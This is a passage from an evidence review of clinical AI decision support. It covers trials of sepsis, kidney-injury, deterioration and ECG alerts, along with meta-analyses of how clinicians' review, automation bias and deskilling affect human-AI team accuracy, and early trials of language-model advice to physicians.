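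In the review by Ceccarelli and colleagues, 40 of 54 AI trials (74%) were positive. This figure counts trials by the direction of their results and doesn't measure how much patients gained, so it doesn't necessarily contradict that prediction. In one of the positive trials, machine-learning prompts increased the share of patients who had a documented conversation about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. In another, decision support for pneumonia was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. The two trials count equally, although the first measured a process and the second had a high risk of bias.

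The labels also depend on what each trial compared. The reviewers called the result neutral when an AI lifestyle program did as well as human coaches (31.7% of participants met the goal, against 31.9%), although matching a human coach could be a good reason to use the software. The tallies are not entirely reliable either, since the reviewers list 16 results from 15 trials of predictive and decision-support systems (11 positive, three neutral, one mixed and one negative).

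In several of the trials, clinicians often did not act on the AI's alerts, a problem also seen with rule-based alerts. In one, an AI system found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records, but clinicians accepted only 22.1% of its alerts and the quality of care did not improve significantly. In a Danish trial, software analyzed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognized 93.7% of cases with its alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance, and they often ignored the alerts. Ceccarelli and colleagues think AI does better when hospitals build it into their workflow, but they acknowledge that no trial in the review tested this directly.

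Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, went further and pooled results where trials had measured the same outcome. They found 31 randomized trials, of which 22 (71%) reported a significant benefit on their main measure, usually a process measure. The pooled effects were less consistent:

| Outcome | Trials | Effect of AI (95% confidence interval) | Certainty of evidence |
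|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular events | 3 | Risk ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.96) | Low |
| Systolic blood pressure | 3 | 3.2 mm Hg lower (5.5 to 0.9 lower) | Low |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 3 | 1.3 mm Hg lower (4.0 lower to 1.4 higher) | Low |
| Heart failure detected | 4 | Risk ratio 1.22 (0.70 to 2.14) | Low |
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 2 | Risk ratio 1.27 (0.49 to 3.28) | Very low |
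| Echocardiograms performed | 2 | Risk ratio 1.03 (0.69 to 1.53) | Very low |

The 31 trials included almost 1.7 million patients, but more than 1.5 million were in a single British trial of AI stethoscopes, which found no significant change in new heart failure diagnoses. The blood pressure results come from only 621 people, about half in groups given phone apps and the rest in comparison groups.

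The reduction in cardiovascular events, the result that matters most to patients, amounts to about 11 fewer events per 1,000 people. It is no longer statistically significant if any one of the three trials is left out, probably in part because the method Ong and colleagues used gives very wide confidence intervals when only two trials remain. More than 90% of the patients came from one Chinese trial of decision support for stroke, which found a significant reduction on its own. Its hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93).

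Only three of the 31 trials had a main outcome that Ong and colleagues considered a hard clinical endpoint, and all three reported a benefit. One was the stroke trial. Another tested AI guidance for a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation and found that the condition returned less often. The third, in Taiwan, sent doctors alerts based on AI readings of electrocardiograms and found fewer deaths within 90 days among 15,965 patients (hazard ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.99). In all three, the software advised and clinicians decided, so AI advice can probably improve patient outcomes in some settings, even though the average reminder has had little measurable effect.

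## Hospital warnings of sepsis, kidney injury and deterioration

On a hospital ward, a nurse may record a patient's vital signs only every four hours, and the patient can become much sicker in between. Software that monitors the health record might detect the decline sooner, or detect a pattern that busy staff have missed. The systems described here are all advisory.

### A simple sepsis alert in five Saudi hospitals

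The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert on 45 wards between October 2019 and July 2021. The software gave patients one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness, and sent an alert if they scored two points within 12 hours. It did not use machine learning, and a nurse could calculate the same score by hand.

In the alert system described in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), a pop-up prompted the bedside nurse to notify the medical team and document that a physician had received the message. The nurse in charge of the ward got a notification on a mobile device. When the physician opened the patient's file, another pop-up called for an assessment and a record of whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. A physician who chose "remind me later" saw the message again the next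 time. The hospitals also trained staff, gave managers a dashboard of response rates and reviewed the figures with them every two weeks.

SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial of sepsis-screening software in 60,055 patients. The software first ran silently on every ward, and then its alerts became visible on five more wards at a time. Among patients who triggered a visible alert, 14.4% had intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of patients whose alert stayed hidden. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reported that the alerts lowered the risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days by 15% (adjusted relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

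However, the raw death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% on wards with visible alerts and 3.1% on wards without them, according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews. The 15% reduction appears only after adjustment for the calendar period and the ward. The adjustment matters because most patients with visible alerts came later in the COVID-19 pandemic, and more of them had COVID-19 (11.8%, against 5.2%). For the adjusted estimate to be right, about 3.7% of these patients would have died without the alerts, a rate roughly a fifth higher than in the comparison group. The pandemic makes this plausible, but the result depends heavily on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alert from the effect of the date.

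*Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician's critique in Sensible Medicine, calls the benefit minuscule and puts the raw figure at one death averted per 1,000 patients. But the raw rates show no benefit, while the adjusted estimate is about one death averted per 206 patients. The critique's other objection, that SCREEN counted only deaths in the hospital, is harder to answer. A patient who went home and died the next week counted as a survivor.

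The alerts may also have caused harm. New dialysis or similar kidney treatment was more common with them (4.5%, against 3.6%), and so were emergency resuscitation calls (1.0%, against 0.6%). Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics, rose from 0.5% to 0.6%. All three differences remained statistically significant after adjustment. More of the patients who triggered a visible alert started new antibiotics during their stay (80.8%, against 72.2%), which could explain the increase in bowel infections. But fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, as would be expected if some were treated for sepsis earlier.

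### Reading risk from a heart tracing

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Taiwanese trial of AI-read electrocardiograms (ECGs) that found fewer deaths among 15,965 patients. The trial is easier to interpret than SCREEN because it randomized individual patients over the same period. The model used the ECG to estimate a patient's risk of death. If that risk exceeded that of 95% of an earlier reference population, the physician received a warning with the AI's report. About a tenth of hospital and emergency patients scored that high. The warning did not prescribe a treatment, so the 39 physicians had to work out what was wrong themselves.

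Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group had died, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The benefit appeared mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), as expected if the warnings were responsible. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. Lin said in the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, since doctors would have given intensive care to the visibly sick ones anyway.

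The overall result was barely statistically significant, and one secondary result looks too good. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group, a reduction of more than 90%. With perhaps 800 high-risk patients in each group, that would be about two deaths compared with 19, so the true effect could easily be much smaller. Several of the researchers may also profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

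Another randomized trial gave physicians an AI reading of the ECG to detect a weak heartbeat. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, 17.1% of hospital patients in the AI group had a heart ultrasound, the natural next test, compared with 17.3% in the control group. Death rates were also similar (4.3% and 4.5%). Since the AI reading did not lead physicians to order more ultrasounds, there was little reason to expect fewer deaths.

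### Turning nurses' worry into a score

Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes. CONCERN, a machine-learning system developed in the United States, uses those patterns to predict whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Every nurse, physician and other prescriber on the team sees a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, updated hourly. The icon does not interrupt anyone or require a response, and the hospitals using it kept their existing rules on when to call for help.

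In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomized 74 units in four hospitals to show the icon or not. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 36% lower with the icon (hazard ratio 0.64, 0.53 to 0.78), and stays were shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which suggests that staff were acting on the warnings.

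NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% in the CONCERN group and 0.95% in the comparison group, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. But the comparison group happened to include 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group only nine, so some of that gap would have existed without the software. The hazard ratio adjusts for intensive care, and applying it to the 0.95% rate gives roughly one death prevented for every 300 patients.

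The trial also counted deaths in an unusual way. The analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so if a patient was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and then died there, the death was not counted. Since CONCERN increased those transfers, it could have moved some deaths out of the count without preventing them. This probably does not explain the whole result. After adjusting for group size, CONCERN patients had about 58 more transfers than expected and about 133 fewer deaths, so deaths would still have been lower even if all 58 of those patients had died. A count of all deaths in the hospital, including those that followed another serious event, would be more convincing.

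### Kidney alerts and the extra deaths in two hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Software can easily detect it because it raises creatinine, a waste product that hospitals measure in routine blood tests. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized trial of 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. For patients in the alert group, clinicians who opened the record saw a pop-up with a notice of the injury and a set of relevant orders. Within 14 days, 21.3% of these patients had died, started dialysis or developed a worse injury, compared with 20.9% under usual care.

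At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, against 8.6% under usual care. Only about 765 of the patients were at these hospitals, and roughly 90 of them died. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in 1,000, but comparing several subgroups makes it more likely that at least one will show such a difference by chance.

Kidney alerts probably do not usually cause this much harm. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 13 studies with 41,837 patients, found no significant change in deaths (risk ratio 0.96, 0.89 to 1.03), compared with a risk ratio of about 1.8 in the two non-teaching hospitals.

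Clinicians might have overreacted to the alert, for example by giving fluids to patients whose kidneys could not clear them or by stopping a drug that the patient needed. In the meta-analysis, dialysis was 16% more common with alerts, which is some indirect support for this, although the extra patients may have needed it. Overreaction would not by itself explain why only the non-teaching hospitals had more deaths. Teaching hospitals may have more doctors available to notice and correct a poor response to an alert, but with two hospitals in one group and four in the other, we cannot separate the effect of staffing from that of other differences between the groups.

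The lack of benefit is easier to explain, because creatinine rises after the kidneys are already damaged and no drug reliably reverses the injury. Pop-up alerts may also be too vague to be useful. Aklilu and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2024) tested this with 4,003 patients. A physician and a pharmacist reviewed each case in the intervention group and sent the medical team specific recommendations. Teams carried out 33.8% of them within 24 hours, compared with 24.3% of the recommendations that the reviewers wrote for control patients but did not send. The combined rate of death, dialysis and worsening injury was 19.8% with the advice and 18.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. More specific advice changed care a little but did not improve outcomes, so vagueness is probably not the main problem.

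### TREWS and the problem of prompt responders

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University. It shows clinicians a warning in the health record and asks them to evaluate the patient, then confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022, *Nature Medicine*) monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analyzed 6,877 who had sepsis and whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did.

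Because the software flagged every patient, this comparison measures the difference between a prompt response and a slow or absent one, and the responses were not assigned at random. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when a patient has a fever and an obvious infection, and hesitate when the signs are confusing. Patients with confusing signs may be more likely to die for other reasons. A well-staffed shift could also produce both faster confirmations and better care in general.

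Suppose 10% of patients with obvious sepsis die and 20% of patients with confusing signs die, regardless of how quickly clinicians respond. If 70% of the promptly confirmed patients have obvious sepsis, 13% of that group will die. If only 40% of the other patients have obvious sepsis, 16% of them will die. Mortality then differs by three percentage points even though prompt confirmation saved no one. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but this removes the bias only to the extent that the health record captures those differences. The bias could also make prompt confirmation look less effective than it is, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

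The FDA cleared TREWS in 2026. Clearance does not require a randomized trial showing fewer deaths, so it leaves this question open.

Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2020) had a better comparison group in *Evaluating a digital sepsis alert in a London multisite hospital network*, a study in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They compared patients whose alerts clinicians could see with patients whose alerts ran silently before the system went live. Visible alerts were associated with 24% lower odds of death within 30 days (odds ratio 0.76, 0.70 to 0.84). Among emergency patients who needed antibiotics, the odds of getting them within an hour of the alert were 71% higher.

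Arabi and colleagues point out that when a hospital starts looking harder for sepsis, it finds milder cases, so the death rate among diagnosed patients falls even if no more patients survive. The London study avoided this common mistake by using the same software to identify both groups. But the hospitals did not introduce the alert in random order, and other improvements in sepsis care over the same period could account for part of the difference.

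### Sending the alert to someone else

Most of these warnings go to the staff already looking after the patient, who may be busy or used to the patient's condition. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, instead texts the rapid response team, critical care staff who assess patients anywhere in the hospital, when a patient's Epic Deterioration Index is 60 or more, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The health record recalculates this score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. Managers wanted to reduce the burden on ward staff and avoid delays. The text goes out without anyone's approval, but the team still decides whether to come and how to treat the patient.

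Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system. Rapid response teams saw them in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

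The figures compare patients before and after the change, without a randomized control group. The odds of death fell by about 24% based on the raw death rates, and by 18% after adjusting for patients' risk. Some of the apparent benefit therefore came from differences between the patients, and the adjustment may not have accounted for all of them. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the health record, and the researchers attribute the result to all the changes together.

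None of the hospitals tested the same alerts with ward doctors as the recipients, so the study cannot show that it mattered who received them. An earlier study, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef and colleagues, 2014), gives some reason to doubt that it did. In that trial, a rapid response team received alerts from a different algorithm for patients on eight wards in St. Louis. With alerts, 17.8% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% without them. A commentary, *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts*, notes that many of the alerts may have fired when patients were not deteriorating. The trial had only 571 patients, far too few to detect a modest effect on deaths.

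Another hospital sent alerts from the Epic index to ward nurses and physicians, who had to discuss the patient together. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a regression discontinuity design, comparing patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be nearly identical apart from the alert. The combined rate of rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests was about 10 percentage points lower just above the threshold (0.8 to 20.1). Fewer rapid response calls counted as an improvement in this study, while RWJBarnabas presented more of them as a sign that its system was working. Either reading can be right, because a call may prevent a crisis or respond to one, so deaths are a better measure for comparing the two systems.

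### Why some warnings helped

More accurate prediction does not explain the pattern. SCREEN's three-point score is crude, and Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) found that the Epic index predicted deterioration slightly less well than NEWS, a score that nurses can calculate on paper. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, found that such scores predict deaths reasonably well but that hospitals using them have seen small and inconsistent improvements at best. Forcing a response is not essential either, since CONCERN only displayed a colored icon.

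The randomized evidence fits better with the earlier point that a warning has to change care, and the treatment has to work.

| Warning | Main recipient | Change in care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | Nurses and physician | More fluids, tests and antibiotics | 15% lower after adjustment, equal before it |
| ECG, risk of death | Physician | More intensive care | 17% lower |
| ECG, weak heartbeat | Physician | No more heart ultrasounds | No difference |
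| CONCERN | Whole care team | More transfers to intensive care | 36% lower, counting first events only |
| Kidney injury (pooled studies) | Mostly treating clinicians | More dialysis | No clear difference |

Arabi and colleagues also describe two randomized trials of sepsis alerts in intensive care, with 442 and 417 patients. Neither found a benefit, perhaps because intensive care nurses watch patients almost continuously and may already have noticed the sepsis before the alert. But both trials were small, and it would take about 12,000 patients per group to reliably detect an effect on deaths as large as the one in the Taiwanese ECG trial.

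This explanation could be wrong, because it comes from looking back at a handful of trials that differed in many other ways. It would be easier to settle whether it matters who receives the alert. A hospital group could randomly assign its hospitals to send the same alert, at the same threshold, to either ward staff or the rapid response team. RWJBarnabas could have done this when it extended its system from one hospital to ten more.

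## How clinicians change the accuracy of AI advice

Whether a clinician's review makes an AI system's output more accurate depends on how often the clinician corrects wrong output and how often they reject correct output.

Suppose an AI system is right with probability a. The clinician corrects a share r of its errors and wrongly overrides a share o of its correct answers. Then:

team accuracy = a + (1 − a)r − a·o

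Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, and a clinician corrects half of its errors but overrides 10% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 100 errors and the clinician fixes 50 of them. The clinician also wrongly overrides 90 of the 900 correct answers, so the team is right 86% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. If the clinician overrides only 2% of the correct answers, or 18 cases, the team is right 93.2% of the time.

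Clinician review improves accuracy only if r/o is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of its wrong answers that the clinician corrects, and o is the share of its right answers that the clinician overrides. With a system that is 90% accurate, the clinician has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to override a right one. With a system that is 99% accurate, the ratio has to exceed 99. The same clinician can therefore improve the accuracy of a mediocre system and reduce that of an excellent one. A clinician who corrects half of the wrong answers can override up to 21% of the right answers from a system that is 70% accurate before review lowers accuracy, but only 0.5% of those from a system that is 99% accurate.

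The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. In the first example, the clinician removes 50 errors and adds 90, so review would still be worthwhile if the errors removed were, on average, more than 1.8 times as harmful as the errors added.

### Teams compared with people alone and AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems. The pooled results use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

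| Comparison | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Team against the better of people or AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Most trials of clinical AI advice only compare people's performance with and without AI.

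Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In one, people identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. To raise accuracy from the AI's 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. In the other, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers.

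This pattern comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, and chance explained only about 2% of the variation in their results. Most of the experiments involved choosing from a fixed set of options. When the task was to create something, such as text or images, teams slightly outperformed the better partner working alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

The gap persists with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI and found that people did better with AI than alone (0.53, 0.45 to 0.61), but that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only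 30 papers at each stage.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that at least 20 of the original 106 experiments were in medicine. It also describes a *JAMA* essay in which Emanuel and colleagues conclude that AI alone may come to outperform supervised AI in parts of medicine, and a 2025 meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues and reports that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone less often than expected. That is a milder result than the loss in the broader meta-analysis, since a team that only matches the AI has not reduced its performance.

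Probably few of the medical experiments involved patients under treatment. Researchers need to know the right answer in every case to score all three arrangements, and past cases with a settled diagnosis are the easiest source. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated encounters. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

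### When clinicians give good advice too little weight

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject a machine's advice even when they know it is more accurate than their own judgment. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. It makes clinicians override correct answers more often.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose past cases from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimates of the probability of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. On average, they were more accurate when they saw the patient's history but not when they saw the AI's estimates, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

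The radiologists moved their own estimates toward the AI's, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect and compare it to algorithm aversion, though the radiologists may simply have misjudged how accurate the AI was.

Giving good advice too little weight wastes some of its value, but it should not make a decision worse than having no advice. Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to a second mistake, treating the AI's estimate as independent of what the radiologist had already seen. For example, a radiologist might think a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, then notice a shadow on the X-ray that raises it to 50%. If the AI flags the same shadow and the radiologist counts the flag as fresh evidence of equal strength, the estimate rises to 80%, even though the flag added no new information.

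In the experiment, the AI's estimates improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would be best to send most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. They measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. The AI saw only the X-ray, so a system that could also read the patient's history might reduce the radiologists' advantage.

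### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It lowers r, because errors get past the reviewer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

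In a more recent experiment with real advice from a language model, 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then revised their answers after seeing the model's answer and its sources (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, the published counts imply that the model alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of the model's answers.

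Both experiments give enough information to calculate r and o:

| Reviewers | AI accuracy | AI errors corrected (r) | Correct answers overridden (o) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, least experienced | 70% | 20% | 20% | 62% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 70% | 25% | 19% | 64% |
| Radiologists, most experienced | 70% | 46% | 18% | 71% |
| Physicians in dermatology | 87.5% | 34% | 10% | 83% |

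Only the most experienced radiologists did better than the AI, and only because it was wrong so often. If they had corrected its wrong answers and overridden its correct ones at the same rates, they would have scored about 79% with an AI that was right 90% of the time. The physicians in dermatology would have done better than the model only if they had overridden fewer than 5% of its correct answers.

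The same group of clinicians can trust AI too little in some cases and too much in others. The physicians in dermatology failed to adopt the model's answer 36% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and abandoned their own answer 35% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Telling them all to trust the AI more would probably reduce the first kind of error and increase the second.

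The mammogram figures probably exaggerate what happens in practice. The AI was fake, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. Some of the correct answers that radiologists overrode may also reflect ordinary disagreement about which category fits.

Automation bias makes a clinician's accuracy when working alone a poor guide to how many AI errors that clinician will catch. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

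In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert, so the problem may not be specific to AI.

### Does using AI erode clinicians' skills?

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. If clinicians lose skill because an AI does part of their work, they may catch fewer of its errors, and r will fall over time. They may also do worse when the AI is unavailable.

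The main clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen during the procedure. Doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer.

Sánchez describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. They included only procedures performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding one were 31% lower in the later period.

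The study was an observational before-and-after comparison with no control group, so seasonal changes or differences between patients that the adjustment missed could explain the fall. Its three months of follow-up were also too short to show whether the fall would last.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

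| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before having it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which is consistent with a modest decline but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The two studies measured different things, though, since the Polish figure includes adenomas smaller than 5 mm.

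The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when the researchers measured their performance without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would still be a problem in a hospital that uses AI continuously. The Norwegian study could also have missed some deskilling among the inexperienced doctors, because they had more than a year of additional practice by the last phase and would normally have improved.

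Deskilling weakens the case for relying on clinicians to catch AI errors, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer autonomous systems, because clinicians would get even less practice at tasks they never handled.

### Can better design and training improve review?

The values of r and o depend on the experiment as well as the clinicians. Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) that most experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answer after each case.

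Explanations of the AI's reasoning seemed to help only when people also received feedback. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11). With both, they tended to do better (0.30, −0.18 to 0.48), although the interval includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned who received feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain this result.

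Even if feedback works, it is harder to provide in a hospital than in an experiment. Berger and colleagues note that feedback is less useful when it is slow or unreliable. A doctor who overrides a warning may not learn the outcome for weeks, if ever, and the patient's recovery would not prove the warning was wrong.

Showing evidence for the AI's answer can raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians who were initially wrong adopted the model's correct answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34.0% if they did not. When physicians were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 34.8% of the time if they thought a source supported the model and 92.0% if they did not. The last two figures come from just 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomize the sources. *Performance of Large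 Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of misleading answers, though the estimates were very imprecise.

There is less evidence on training. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The course did not fully protect them from bad advice. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

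The order of work may matter too. Qian, Liu and colleagues found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner finished and handed over to the other.

Some advice is also easier to check, which Sánchez suggests could explain why AI has helped more with detecting polyps and breast cancers than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can recheck a marked spot on an image within seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis can take nearly as much thought as making one. Sánchez acknowledges that no trial has tested this explanation directly.

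Another approach is to change which cases the clinician reviews. Suppose the AI from the first example, which is right 90% of the time overall, is confident in 80% of cases, and is right in 97.5% of those and 60% of the rest. If the clinician reviews only the uncertain cases, with the same r of 0.5 and o of 0.10, accuracy in those cases rises from 60% to 74%. Overall accuracy is then 92.8%, compared with 86% when the clinician reviews every case.

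The example assumes that the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and that the clinician is as good at reviewing hard cases as easy ones. It also gives the cases where the AI is confident to an autonomous system. Experiments give some support for dividing the work, since *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. But that finding came from comparing different studies, and only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance.

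## Language-model advice to clinicians

A large language model (LLM) is software trained on huge amounts of text to reply to written instructions. An LLM can read a doctor's notes on almost any patient and suggest diagnoses, tests or treatments, whereas a sepsis alert flags only one condition. Researchers first tested this advice on written cases, and only recently began to measure how it affects patients.

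### Experiments on written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians in late 2023 to work with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Both groups could use their normal references, such as Google. Each physician had an hour for up to six never-published cases from real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored all of these parts, so the score measures reasoning as well as the final answer.

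Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Sánchez points out that the interval rules out a large benefit from access to the model but not a modest one. The result for GPT-4 alone is less precise because the model answered each case only three times. Its lead over physicians without AI could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

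It is unclear why the physicians gained so little from a model that outscored them. Goh and colleagues had refined their own prompt over several rounds, and they suggest that training physicians to write better prompts might help. Physicians may also have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial tested neither explanation. The result may not apply to other tasks. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a similar trial with 92 physicians, found that GPT-4 raised scores on questions about managing patients.

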